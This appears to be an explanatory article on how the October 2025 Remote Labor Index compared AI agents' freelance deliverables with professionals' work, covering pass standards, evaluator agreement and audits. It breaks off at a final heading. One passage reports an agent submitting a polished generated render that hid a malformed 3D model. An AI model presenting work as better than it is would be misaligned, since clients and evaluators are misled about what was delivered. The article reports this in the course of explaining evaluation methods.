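# How the October 2025 Remote Labor Index study judged AI work against freelancers' work

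## What the study set out to measure

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures how much paid computer work AI can do without human help. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, published it in October 2025. They gave 240 freelance projects to six AI systems, then had people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of a professional's. The best system's work met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. The top score has since reached 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the AI model of the same name.

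The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules that lets researchers compare AI models. It tests agents, which are AI models that can take many steps on their own using tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop software. Unlike a plain chatbot, which replies to a question and stops, an agent asked to draw a floor plan can open the client's sketch, write a drawing script, check the result and try again.

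The paper has more than forty authors. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety is one of six lead authors, and the senior authors include Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of Scale AI.

### The gap between test scores and paid work

By 2025 AI models had improved quickly on tests of knowledge and reasoning, but it was unclear how much of that progress would carry over to paid work. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to measure directly how well AI does paid work. They argued that existing agent benchmarks were of limited use for this because most cover a single skill, such as software engineering or basic computer use, and others collect simple tasks that many professions share. The Center for AI Safety also wrote in its newsletter that the older tests capture useful abilities but "don't measure how AIs can affect the economy".

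The closest existing benchmark was OpenAI's GDPval, a collection of tasks from a wide range of professions. Models already came near human quality on some of these tasks, which Mazeika and colleagues took as a sign that AI could help people at work. But GDPval had not tested whether AI could carry out a whole commission, from the client's request to the finished files.

Freelance work suits that purpose because each job is self-contained. As Scale AI explained when it announced the benchmark, a job has a clear brief, a price and something to hand over at the end, so one can ask whether an AI could have done it in the freelancer's place. Because RLI measures replacement, an agent could score close to zero and still be a great help to freelancers. Suppose an agent animates most of a one-minute advertisement well but leaves out the last scene. The project counts as a failure, even though a human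 animator might gladly start from that file and save a day.

The study was also meant as a step towards measuring automation in general, beyond the current list of tasks. Earlier machines automated particular tasks. The electronic calculator, for example, put human calculators out of work but could not do the jobs they retrained for. Mazeika and colleagues argue that AI may be different. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, without merely being fitted to the test, would probably have general skills much like a person's and could therefore learn new jobs as they appeared. This inference requires a score near the top of the scale and a set of projects that represents remote work as a whole, and the authors acknowledge that theirs leaves out several kinds of work.

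### What a project contains

Every project has three parts. The brief is a written description of the work and of the files the client wants. The input files are the materials the freelancer needed to start, such as photographs, measurements, a spreadsheet or a voice recording. The reference deliverable is the freelancer's finished work, which evaluators later compare with the AI's. The freelancer also supplied the brief and the input files, which gives some assurance that they contain enough information to do the job. The researchers then put every brief into the same form, with separate headings for the work, the material provided and the deliverables.

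The projects vary a good deal in size. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes, among others, an advertisement for a tree-care company, made as about 60 seconds of flat 2D animation. The only input is a recording of the voiceover. Another client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a marquise-cut stone instead of the emerald-cut one, as a 3D model and as photorealistic images in rose and yellow gold.

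An apartment renovation involves much more work. The client provides a scanned floor plan from the property register, photographs of the bathroom and some extra measurements. The client expects three bathroom designs, each with at least three rendered views, a materials board and the 3D source files. The designer must also produce six furniture layouts, dimensioned in feet and inches although the original plan is metric. The designer then picks one layout as final and draws separate plans for its ceiling and lighting, toilet installation, electrical equipment and floor finishes. The client also needs a clean, to-scale tracing of the original plan. Much of this is routine for an interior designer, but the files have to be consistent with one another.

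Mazeika and colleagues also recorded how long each project took the professional and what it cost:

| | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Human working time | 28.9 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Price | $632.60 | $200 |

The means are far higher than the medians because a few projects are very large, with prices up to $22,500 and working times up to 450 hours. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass, so a $22,500 project counts the same as a $50 one.

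The professionals reported these prices and times themselves, often in round numbers, and where someone gave a range, the researchers used the midpoint. Prices exist for 95% of the projects and times for 84%. The prices add up to $143,991, which Scale AI's announcement describes as what the freelancers earned on the 240 projects. That is slightly inaccurate, because some projects have no price and some prices are the professional's estimate of a fair fee for redoing the work from scratch. The researchers did not adjust for inflation. Most of the projects with a known date were less than five years old, so the total probably understates what the same work would cost now, though not by much.

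### How the researchers collected the projects

The researchers started with the 64 job categories on Upwork, a large online marketplace for freelancers. They removed categories that would not fit a standardized test, such as those that need physical labor or conversation with the client. This left 43 categories according to the body of the paper, or 45 according to its appendix. For each remaining category, they posted a job advertisement asking freelancers to sell samples of work they had already done.

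The researchers recruited 358 freelancers with verified Upwork accounts, who on average had worked 2,341 hours, done 89 jobs and earned $23,364 on the platform. They collected 550 projects from these freelancers, paying between $15 and $200 for each, with an average of $41. Freelancers who have to choose a sample may well choose a good one, which would make the reference deliverables somewhat better than typical Upwork jobs. Mazeika and colleagues do not estimate the size of any such effect.

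Several rounds of review followed. A project stayed in only if:

- the brief and input files were complete, with nothing further to ask the client
- the professional's work really did fulfil the brief
- evaluators could open all the files in a web browser, if necessary after conversion to another format

The researchers also removed personal details. They blurred clients' faces and replaced company names and logos with invented ones, but otherwise tried to keep the clients' wording.

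Most of the surviving projects, 207 of them, came from the freelancers who answered the advertisements. The researchers bought or commissioned 7 more to cover some of the many unusual marketplace jobs that fit no standard category. Another 33 came from digital work found online, where the author gave permission and supplied a price and a working time. These counts add up to 247, seven more than the final 240, perhaps because they date from before the last round of cuts.

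The 240 projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The largest include video and animation, 3D modeling, graphic design, audio production, architecture and game development. Fewer projects involve data analysis, translation or market research. The Remote Labor Index deliberately covers a different mix of work from earlier agent benchmarks, which focus heavily on programming, research and writing.

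RLI covers the variety of freelance work better than earlier benchmarks did, but its mix of projects doesn't match the market's proportions. The evidence that its projects take a typical amount of time is fairly good. Mazeika and colleagues drew a random sample of 60 Upwork freelancers, looked at 275 of their completed jobs and found that the average working time matched RLI's. RLI projects also took people more than twice as long, on average, as tasks in the earlier benchmarks used for comparison, GDPval and the mostly technical HCAST. The evidence on the mix of work is weaker. To show that freelance work is mostly something other than coding and writing, the researchers had a language model sort the names of Upwork's categories. This method gives a category with few jobs the same weight as one with many, and they acknowledge that a count of actual jobs would tilt more towards software.

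The researchers published 10 of the projects, along with the software evaluators use to view the files, so that outsiders can see what the test is like. They keep the other 230 private, partly to protect the people and companies involved and partly to prevent contamination. AI developers train their models on text and images from the internet, and a model trained on a project and its solution would get credit for reproducing that solution. None of the project descriptions turn up in a web search. Some of the reference deliverables that came from online sources can still be viewed there, though not downloaded as a complete set of files, and the researchers listed websites to block for those projects.

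According to both the paper and Scale AI's leaderboard page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, only the 230 private projects count towards the scores. The published percentages fit a total of 240 better. One of the October scores on the leaderboard is 2.08%, which matches five passes out of 240, while five out of 230 would be 2.17%. If the total is 240, the headline result of 2.5% means six projects passed.

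### The six agents and their setup

The agents came from five companies and were among the strongest available at the time. An agent's results depend partly on its setup, meaning the software, tools, instructions, time and budget its underlying model has to work with. RLI does not prescribe a setup, and the October tests used three kinds.

| Agent | Developer | Setup in the main results |
|---|---|---|
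| Manus | Butterfly Effect | The product's own |
| ChatGPT agent | OpenAI | The product's own |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Command line |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Computer use |
| Grok 4 | xAI | Command line |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | Command line |

Manus and ChatGPT agent were finished products with built-in tools, and the researchers added no setup of their own. Nearly all of the Manus work dates from June 2025, months before the paper appeared.

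In the command-line setup, which used the open-source program OpenHands, the model worked by typing commands and writing code, without seeing a screen. To make multimedia projects possible, the researchers added three tools: one from OpenAI for generating and editing images, one from OpenAI for speech, and Google's Veo 3 for video. They told the agents to use these wherever a project needed them. Scale AI's leaderboard page lists the media tools as available to every agent, but the paper describes them only for the command-line setup.

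Computer use is closer to how a person works than using the command line alone. Scale AI built an environment in which the model controls a remote Linux desktop by taking screenshots and operating the mouse and keyboard. The model can also edit files and run commands. Sessions ended after one hour by default. GPT-5, the only model the researchers tried both ways, did worse with the desktop than with the command line alone. They concluded that models could not yet take full advantage of a graphical environment, and reported GPT-5's command-line result as its main score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got extra instructions, based on advice from early users, to inspect screenshots of its files and check its code for errors before finishing.

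The researchers instructed the agent to read the brief, create only the deliverables it described and hand them over. They also told it, "Do not ask any questions." A separate note listed the file formats that the evaluators' software could open. The ban on questions differs from freelance work, where a designer who is unsure about a measurement can message the client. The researchers had tried to compensate by keeping only projects whose briefs were complete without further information.

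The agents' deliverables cost $2.34 each to produce on average, and the professionals' average price was about 270 times that. The leaderboard page gives a maximum budget of $30 per project, which no agent exceeded. The budget does not seem to have limited the agents, since the typical run used less than a tenth of it. The time limit is harder to rule out, because an hour at a remote desktop is short for a project that took a professional a day and a half, and the paper does not report how often the agents reached that limit.

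## How the pass standard was defined

Mazeika and colleagues first tried using rubrics to decide whether an agent's work was good enough. A rubric lists separate criteria for one project, and the evaluator scores each on its own before adding up the results. In these early trials, they found that a deliverable could satisfy the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in work that is hard to specify, such as design.

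For example, the client for the tree-care company's advertisement wants bold typography, a natural palette, plenty of icons, subtle character animation and smooth transitions. Each of these could become a rubric item. A video with thick lettering, a green background, a few icons and a figure that waves one arm would score well, even if it looked amateurish. A longer rubric would help somewhat, but it's hard to write yes-or-no questions in advance about the spacing of the text or the timing of a cut. The paper gives no figures on how often poor work passes a rubric, so it's unclear whether better rubrics would have solved the problem.

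The researchers replaced the rubrics with one overall judgment, modeled on how experts review research papers and grant applications. An RLI evaluator reads the brief, looks at the input files and the reference deliverable, and opens as many of the AI's files as needed to reach a confident verdict. The evaluator then gives a single rating with a written justification.

A single overall rating is also quicker than a rubric. An evaluator who finds an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes doesn't need to check thirty more criteria. But a single rating contains less information than a completed rubric, and two evaluators can fail the same deliverable for unrelated reasons, so the wording of the ratings matters a good deal.

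### The three ratings

Evaluators choose from a three-point scale:

1. The AI deliverable satisfies the brief less well than the reference does, or its quality is significantly lower, "such that it would not be accepted by a reasonable client".
2. The AI deliverable satisfies the brief as well as the reference does, and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work.
3. Everything in rating 2 holds, and the AI deliverable is also better overall than the reference.

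A project passes if it gets a 2 or a 3, after a vote among several evaluators. The automation rate is then:

Automation rate = (projects rated 2 + projects rated 3) ÷ all projects × 100%

A 3 counts the same as a 2 under the pass standard, so an agent cannot make up for failed projects by outdoing the professional on others. The researchers kept the two ratings separate partly because they feed into the Elo score, a relative score based on comparisons between deliverables. In the Elo score, a 3 is a win against the human, a 2 is a tie and a 1 is a loss. The researchers also thought the distinction might become more useful once agents came close to human quality.

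The reasonable-client standard is meant to keep evaluators' own tastes out of the verdict. An evaluator who finds Halloween decorations tacky still has to consider whether someone who ordered Halloween advertisements would accept the ones submitted. The verdict is therefore an evaluator's prediction about an imagined buyer, not a decision by the customer who originally commissioned the work.

The prediction also doesn't cover what happens after delivery, so an advertisement can pass even if it wouldn't have sold anything. Mazeika and colleagues left out kinds of work that take time to assess, such as search engine optimization, where a client may wait months to see whether a website rises in the search results.

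Price is not part of any of the ratings. The AI deliverables cost only a few dollars each to produce, and a client who refused a plain logo at $200 might happily take it for $5. A test that accounted for price would probably give higher scores, but it would measure the demand for cheap work, whereas RLI is meant to measure whether an AI can do the freelancer's job.

### Work that fits none of the ratings

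Rating 2 combines two conditions. The AI's work has to match the reference in satisfying the brief, and a reasonable client has to be willing to accept it. Usually a deliverable meets both conditions or neither, but the other combinations are possible:

| | Client would accept | Client would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfies the brief as well as the reference | 2, or 3 if better overall | 1 if quality is significantly lower |
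| Satisfies the brief less well than the reference | No rating fits exactly | 1 |

Read literally, the rating scale has no place for work that a client would accept but that satisfies the brief slightly less well than the professional's version. For example, one RLI client wants an interactive dashboard about why some countries are happier than others, with a world map shaded by happiness score and a second chart that highlights whichever country the visitor selects. If an agent built all this correctly, except that small countries were harder to click on than in the professional's version, many clients would accept the dashboard. Yet it couldn't receive a 2, which requires work to satisfy the brief at least as well as the professional's version, and a 1 wouldn't fit either, because that rating describes work the client would refuse.

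The evaluator could give a 2 because Mazeika and colleagues explain that judging whether the AI did "at least as well" as the human means judging whether a reasonable client would accept the result. Their training materials also told evaluators to judge each deliverable as a whole from the client's perspective. The evaluator could instead give a 1 because the formal definition of the automation rate mentions only the comparison with the human deliverable, and they treat a pass as at least a tie, which a slightly worse dashboard does not achieve. The instructions lean towards the client's decision if anything, but two careful evaluators could disagree here without either misreading them.

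The wording is less strict about polish. Rating 1 refers to "significantly" lower quality, so a deliverable that does everything in the brief can look a little less refined than the professional's and still get a 2. This leeway is limited because briefs often include quality among the requirements. If a client orders "high-quality" animations, dull ones arguably fail to satisfy the brief.

Each of the 240 projects is worth about 0.4 percentage points, so the gap between the two readings could change a score even if it affected only a few projects. If evaluators had failed three of Manus's deliverables that were acceptable but slightly worse than the reference, passing them would have raised its score from 2.5% to 3.75%. The paper doesn't report how many cases were borderline, but there were probably few in October 2025, since Mazeika and colleagues describe most AI deliverables at the time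 as having glaring errors. As agents improve, more of their work should be close in quality to the professional's, and the choice between the two readings will affect more projects.

The comparison may also influence how evaluators imagine the client. Someone who hires a freelancer normally sees one finished version, but the evaluator sees two, and a decent floor plan can look weak beside an excellent one. But the reference also shows how an experienced person interpreted the brief and what level of finish counted as good enough. Without it, evaluators would have to guess both, and their guesses might vary more than their reactions to a side-by-side comparison.

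### Shorter versions of the rule

Most people will see a shorter version of the standard than the one in the paper. Scale AI's leaderboard page describes a passing deliverable as "at least as good as the human standard", then defines this as work that a reasonable client would accept. Further down, the page describes the evaluator's task as deciding whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the reference, "such that" a reasonable client would accept it. The paper's rating 2 uses "and" instead, which makes acceptance a separate requirement, while "such that" makes it read more like a consequence of matching the professional. The page also shortens the three ratings to failing, meeting or exceeding the standard, and a reader who sees only those labels cannot tell which one applies to the slightly worse dashboard.

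The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update states the two conditions separately. It describes RLI as measuring how often agents work at a quality "a paying client would actually accept", then defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the human's. Scale AI's launch announcement refers to "a professional standard a client would accept" but does not mention the comparison with a finished human version. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls the rule a "professional-acceptance standard" on its page about the benchmark. Its description refers to what professionals deliver in general, but not to matching one particular professional's work.

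The pass standard is stricter if it means matching the professional's work than if it means being acceptable to a reasonable client. The researchers kept a project only if a reasonable client would accept the professional's work, and for most projects a client had already paid for it. AI work that is just as good should therefore be acceptable too. But a professional may do better than the client would have settled for, so AI work can fall short of the professional's and still be acceptable.

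The difference depends on how far the reference deliverables exceed the minimum a client would accept. If the freelancers mostly sold the researchers their better work, the difference could be noticeable. An evaluator who insisted on a match would then fail some deliverables that clients would have accepted, so the automation rate would slightly understate the share of acceptable work.

### Allowances for flaws in the human work

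Because professionals also make mistakes, which paying customers may overlook, Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to allow a "zone of acceptable error". If the reference deliverable had minor flaws or lacked a non-critical component, evaluators were to hold the AI's work to the same standard and not penalize it for similar omissions.

Such cases could easily arise in the apartment renovation. Its electrical plan is supposed to show outlets, switches, appliance points and mounting heights, with a legend. If the designer forgot the mounting height of one switch, an evaluator should not fail an agent's plan for also leaving out a height. The right judgment is less clear if the agent gives every height but leaves out a legend entry. The instruction's phrase "similar omissions" could mean omissions of the same kind or of about the same importance. Holding the agent and the designer to the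 same standard suggests the broader meaning, and a client would probably see it that way too.

The allowance makes the standard vary from project to project. An agent's work can be slightly careless and still pass if the professional's work was slightly careless too. The allowance doesn't apply when the professional's work was flawless, although an evaluator could still decide that a reasonable client wouldn't mind a trivial fault. The standard can't fall very low, because the researchers had already removed projects where the human work was unacceptable and because the allowance covers only minor flaws. Evaluators had instructions to stop early and fail the project once they found a critical flaw that made the deliverable unusable.

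The researchers made a smaller adjustment for some projects in which the professional's reference deliverable contains extra features that they left out of the brief. An agent cannot know about these features, but an evaluator comparing the two versions might mark it down for omitting them. In a short pop-up note in the file-viewing software, the researchers told evaluators to ignore the extra features in the human version and stressed that the AI deliverable should not include them. Fewer than 20 projects, or less than one in twelve, have notes of any kind, so the notes cannot have changed the overall result much.

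### One attempt, pass or fail

The automation rate gives no partial credit. Scale AI's announcement describes an agent that had to change the cut of the diamond in a client's ring. The agent ignored the image it was given and generated two amateurish pictures of two different rings. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update includes what appears to be the same commission, attempted by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The Center considers this ring much better than earlier attempts but still unprofessional, because the prongs that hold the stone have a crude, rounded shape. It adds that a client would not accept the work as finished. A jeweler could perhaps correct the prongs and use the rest, while the two mismatched pictures would be of little use, but neither attempt adds anything to the automation rate.

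The paper's financial measures depend on the same verdict. "Dollars earned" adds up the human prices of the projects an agent passed. Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or about 1.2%, which is less than half its automation rate because the projects it passed were cheaper than average. Another measure, "autoflation", is the percentage by which the cost of all the projects would fall if buyers used the cheapest acceptable method for each:

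Autoflation = 1 − (sum of the cheapest acceptable costs ÷ sum of the human costs)

If an agent does a $200 project acceptably for $2, the buyer saves $198. If it fails, even narrowly, the formula treats the agent's cost as infinite, so the buyer pays the human price. The formula ignores any saving from hiring a freelancer to repair the AI's version. That makes sense for a study of full replacement, but a business deciding whether to use AI would want to count it.

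The agent also gets only one chance to deliver. A freelancer can often send a draft and revise it after hearing from the client, but RLI evaluators judge the agent's files as submitted. The freelancers mostly supplied finished work from past jobs, which may well have gone through several rounds of comments. If so, the agent's first submission is compared with a human's final one. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how many rounds the human work went through, so it's hard to know how large this disadvantage is.

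An agent can still revise its own work before handing it over. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety added a second AI agent as a critic, which reviews the deliverable as a demanding client might and sends it back for changes until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center found that this improved results. But the critic has only the brief to go on, so it can't anticipate a particular client's personal objections, such as a dislike of the lettering.

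The ban on questions has a similar effect, because even a complete brief can leave an agent with many decisions. In principle, these don't have to resemble the professional's, because raters judge how well each version satisfies the brief, so an agent can pass with a different layout for the same living room.

### Two projects under the rule

Two examples from the paper show the difference between a pass and a fail. In one, a company wants 3D animations of its new earbuds for marketing. It provides three photographs of the earbuds, an image showing how the replaceable battery works and a picture of the charging case. The animations have to present the silicone tips, the stem that swaps out for a new battery, the case, and the left and right markings. The freelancer has to deliver five short video clips and 3D models of the earbuds and the case.

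GPT-5 failed this project with a rating of 1. The paper doesn't give the evaluators' reasons, but one can follow the decision they had to make. They first had to check for both the five clips and the 3D models, since videos without the models would be incomplete. Then they had to judge whether the clips show the company's own earbuds, with the same shape in every clip, and whether a viewer can understand how the battery comes out. Because the client intends to advertise with these videos, stiff movement or plastic-looking materials could be enough for a refusal even if everything else is right, and a rubric would have trouble catching those flaws.

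In the other, much smaller project, a client wants two fun Halloween advertisements for Facebook that use the recipe photographs provided. The advertisements must clearly include the words "SPOOKTACULAR SALE", "20% off site wide" and "Coupon Code: SPOOKY20", and use playful seasonal visuals to draw attention to the dishes and the offer. Manus used an image generator and passed.

The evaluator can check most of this brief at a glance. There should be two images, the dishes should be recognizable, and the lettering should be correct. Image generators often produced garbled text, and the training materials specifically warned evaluators to look for it. The zone of acceptable error could also apply. If the professional had written "sitewide" as one word, an evaluator shouldn't fail the AI for doing the same. The evaluator then has to judge whether the advertisements are fun and playful enough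 for a client to run them, and many different designs would meet that standard.

The lack of partial credit matters more for the earbud project because it has more parts. The client needs seven good files, counting the earbuds and the case as separate models, compared with two for the Halloween sale. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent had an independent 80% chance of getting each file right. It would complete both advertisements 64% of the time and the full earbud set only 21% of the time. The actual chances aren't independent, since a bad model of the earbuds would spoil most of the clips, and an animation is also much harder to make than an advertisement.

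The paper presents the Halloween advertisements as a success but doesn't specify whether they scored a 2 or a 3. With either score, they count as one project out of 240 in the automation rate, as the earbud animations would have if they had passed.

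## Who the judges were and how they reached a verdict

RLI's evaluators were not the original clients and had to predict what a client would decide, so the automation rate is only as reliable as their predictions.

### The evaluators

The researchers describe the evaluators as trained workers and subject experts. On its leaderboard page, Scale AI calls all of them "trained experts" and says a verdict can require knowledge of a field, for instance to tell whether an architectural plan is correct. The Center for AI Safety said in its July 2026 update that Scale Labs, the part of Scale AI that publishes the leaderboard, runs the evaluations.

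The paper doesn't give the number of evaluators, their pay or their qualifications, and it doesn't explain how the researchers matched experts to projects. The projects fall into 23 categories, from music to contract law, so nobody could be an expert in all of them.

The matching matters most for faults that only a specialist would notice. It takes some experience to see that a toilet installation plan leaves too little room for the pipes, and an evaluator without that experience might pass a plan that a builder couldn't use. But a client who hires an interior designer usually can't check the plumbing either, so a layperson may be quite good at predicting whether the client would accept the work. They may be less good at judging whether it matches the professional's, which the pass standard also involves.

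The researchers tested GPT-5 in two setups, so there were seven sets of 240 deliverables, or 1,680 in all. Each deliverable received two or three evaluations, which took 11.4 minutes on average. At that rate, the pass-or-fail verdicts would have taken roughly 640 to 960 hours, or four to six months for one person working full time. A fairly small team could have done all the evaluations, in which case one unusually strict or lenient person could have influenced many of the verdicts.

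### One evaluation from start to finish

Before giving any verdicts, evaluators had to go through instructional videos and documents. These explained the reasonable client and the allowance for small flaws in the human work, and warned of common faults in AI output. The faults include nonsensical text, objects that change their appearance from one file to the next, and images made of pixels where the client needs vector graphics, which stay sharp at any size. The warnings help evaluators catch problems that are easy to miss, such as a logo that looks fine on a screen but would blur on the side of a van.

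The evaluator first reviews the brief and the professional's reference deliverable, then the AI's files, all in a web-based viewer that handles the projects' dozens of file types. The viewer plays video and audio, displays spreadsheets and source code, runs web games, and shows 3D models and architectural drawings that would otherwise need specialist software.

The viewer has gaps, such as limited support for Photoshop files with complex layer effects. It is also better suited to checking how a drawing looks than how easily another architect could edit it. In its July 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety wrote that proper evaluation means opening the files in the right professional applications and using them competently, which is more than the October 2025 paper describes.

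Evaluators have to open more than the most attractive file, because that file can make the work look much better than it is. In one example from the update, GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, delivered a good-looking picture of the renovated bathroom. The picture came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed and had no textures.

The researchers asked evaluators to spend no more than 20 minutes on each verdict. They chose this limit after preliminary tests and did not enforce it strictly, though few evaluations ran over. Twenty minutes is short for the largest projects. The apartment renovation requires at least 23 renders, boards, layouts and plans. An evaluator who divided the 20 minutes among them would have about 52 seconds for each, with no time left for the brief or the designer's own version. For an eight-minute video, watching both versions in full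 takes 16 minutes.

In October 2025 evaluators seldom needed to look at everything, because most AI deliverables had obvious errors and evaluators could fail a project as soon as they found one critical flaw. A fail could therefore take a minute or two, but a pass required checking every important part, so passes probably took longer than the 11.4-minute average for all verdicts. If the time limit did affect a verdict, it more likely led to a wrong pass than a wrong fail, because a hurried evaluator is more likely to miss a flaw than to find one that isn't there.

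Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluation to become slower and evaluators to disagree more often as AI work improved. They suggested limiting the disagreement by using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time.

Each evaluator chooses one of the three ratings and then writes down the reasons for it. The evaluators work independently, and the majority decides. The body of the paper describes three evaluations per deliverable, while its appendix mentions two to three. Both descriptions would be correct if the researchers skipped the third evaluation whenever the first two agreed, since it could not have changed the result.

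Voting is especially useful when acceptable work is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that each evaluator wrongly passed 5% of unacceptable deliverables. Manus failed 234 projects, so a single evaluator would wrongly pass about 12 of them, twice as many as the six that Manus actually passed. If the evaluators' mistakes were independent, the chance that at least two out of three would make the same mistake is:

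3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

That comes to fewer than two wrong passes out of 234. In practice the benefit is smaller, because evaluators sometimes make the same mistake; for example, a convincing fake render could fool all three.

### Whether evaluators knew which work was the AI's

The paper does not describe any blinding for RLI, meaning that judges aren't told whose work they are judging, as in many experiments. Evaluators saw one deliverable labeled as the reference and the other as the alternative, and their training had covered typical AI faults, so they almost certainly knew which one the AI had produced.

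This could have made the evaluators too harsh on the AI. Someone who expects garbled text and warped objects will look harder for them, and may object to an oddity in the AI's work that they would overlook in a person's. The zone of acceptable error, which requires evaluators to treat similar flaws alike, should reduce this bias, but only for flaws they notice in both versions.

Evaluators could also have been too lenient, for instance because they were impressed that a machine had managed the job at all. This seems less likely, since they were instructed to think like a client, who would care mainly about the result. So the lack of blinding probably made the automation rate slightly too low.

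OpenAI's GDPval benchmark does use blinding. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabeled deliverables, one from a model and one from a person.

The RLI researchers couldn't simply have copied this method, because their evaluators need to know which version is the reference to allow for its minor flaws and ignore any extra features that the brief doesn't mention. The evaluators would also have recognized much of the AI work without a label. For example, an experienced illustrator is unlikely to have made a child-like drawing out of circles and rectangles.

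But the researchers could have kept the reference label and hidden the origin of the alternative by sometimes showing evaluators a second professional's work, without telling them when. This would also have shown how often one competent freelancer's work passes when evaluators compare it with another's. If only 70% passed, say, an agent as good as a typical freelancer should score about 70%, not 100%. The paper reports no such comparison. It would have been fairly expensive, since commissioning 50 projects a second time at RLI's average price would cost about $32,000.

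Blinding the evaluators would probably have made little difference to the October 2025 scores. An evaluator's expectations matter more when the decision is close, but a corrupt file or an eight-second video in place of an eight-minute one is unacceptable whoever made it.

### How often evaluators agreed

Mazeika and colleagues revised the instructions and checked the evaluators' work until agreement reached at least 85% on a random subset of the projects. With the final instructions, evaluators gave the same verdict 94.4% of the time, which the researchers present as evidence of high reliability. On its leaderboard page, Scale AI attributes this figure to the majority vote, but agreement is normally measured by comparing individual verdicts before any vote.

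The figure is less impressive than it looks, because nearly everything failed. Two evaluators who failed every project without opening a single file would agree 100% of the time. To see how much agreement could arise by chance, suppose that two evaluators each pass a share *p* of the deliverables, but choose them at random. They agree when both pass a deliverable or both fail it:

Chance agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

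Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that would have been possible:

Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the evaluators agreed no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agreed. The researchers don't report kappa or the evaluators' individual pass rates, so any correction has to assume a pass rate. With the observed agreement fixed at 94.4%, the results are:

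| Share of work each evaluator passes | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 82.0% | 0.69 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.89 |

Agreement of 94.4% would be excellent if half of the work passed, but it's only moderate if each evaluator passed 5%. The 85% target was also not demanding, because evaluators who failed 95% of the projects at random would have met it easily.

At a 5.6% disagreement rate, two evaluators who judge the same 1,000 deliverables would disagree about 56. If each passes 50, then each must have passed 28 that the other failed, and both passed the remaining 22. Each therefore agrees with only 44% of the other's pass verdicts. If each passes 100 instead, that figure rises to 72%. In both cases, each agrees with the great majority of the other's fail verdicts.

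Pairs of evaluators disagreed on 5.6% of the deliverables. In each disagreement, one evaluator passed the work and the other failed it, so evaluators must have passed at least 2.8% on average, and more if both ever passed the same deliverable. The final pass rates of the six agents average about 1.8%. If the agreement figure comes from a similar mix of deliverables, individual evaluators must have passed a good deal of work that failed in the end, because their colleagues outvoted them or the researchers overruled them.

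Kappa tends to be low whenever one verdict is rare, even if the evaluators are careful, so a low kappa would not make the finding that agents failed almost everything wrong. That finding depends mainly on the failures, where agreement was very high. The ranking of the agents is less reliable because it depends on the few passes. Manus had six, and Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had five each, so one disputed project could change the order.

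### Checks for wrong verdicts

Evaluators can agree and still be wrong, so the researchers also re-examined some verdicts themselves. They checked passes much more thoroughly than failures.

The researchers audited every case in which an evaluator had rated the AI's work as good as the human's or better. This was feasible because there were few such cases. The published rates imply 27 passes in the final results, counting both GPT-5 setups. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts the audit overturned, a number that would show how often evaluators were too generous.

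The audit was worthwhile because a few wrong passes can considerably distort a low score. The researchers say autoflation, their measure of falling project costs, is also sensitive to such errors. A single wrong pass on an expensive project would add a large saving to the measure that no buyer could get.

To check the failure verdicts, two authors randomly sampled 50 projects and evaluated one randomly chosen AI deliverable from each. They found no case in which evaluators had wrongly preferred the human version. From this they calculated, with 95% confidence, that such errors affected at most 5.8% of comparisons.

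The calculation works as follows. If a share *q* of all comparisons contained a wrongly failed deliverable, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 50 would be (1 − *q*)⁵⁰. The upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *q*)⁵⁰ = 0.05

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058

If the true share were any higher, a sample with no errors would have been quite unlikely, with a chance below one in 20.

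The check found no projects that evaluators had wrongly failed, but its upper bound on the rate of such errors was 5.8%. Manus had six recorded passes and 234 failures, so at that rate it could have had about 14 more passes, which would raise its score from 2.5% to 8.3%. Applying this bound to Manus alone assumes that evaluators made mistakes equally often with each agent, because the check covered all the agents together. They may have made more with Manus, the best agent, whose work was more often close to acceptable.

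The researchers call the 5.8% a false negative rate, but they define it as a share of all sampled comparisons, most of which involved bad work. The term usually means the share of good work that judges wrongly reject. If evaluators had missed 14 acceptable Manus projects and passed six, they would have rejected 70% of Manus's acceptable work, yet the researchers' rate would still be within the bound.

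Lower error rates would be even harder to detect. If evaluators had wrongly failed 1% of the deliverables, a random sample of 50 would contain no such case about 60% of the time, even though correcting the errors would raise Manus's score by about a percentage point. Bringing the upper bound down to 1% would have required about 300 comparisons without an error. At 11.4 minutes each, they would have taken roughly 57 hours, which is modest compared with the hundreds of hours spent on the main evaluation.

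The two authors also presumably knew which version was the AI's. If they shared the evaluators' expectations, their check could not reveal a bias against AI work. The check is better evidence that the evaluators weren't careless, for example by failing a project after opening the wrong file.

The researchers could remove every wrong pass they found, but they looked for wrong fails only in a small sample, so any remaining errors probably make the automation rate too low. Even in the extreme case of 14 missed passes, Manus would still have failed more than nine projects in ten. The check is therefore enough to support the main finding of October 2025, but not to show which of the six agents was best.

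### What outsiders can check

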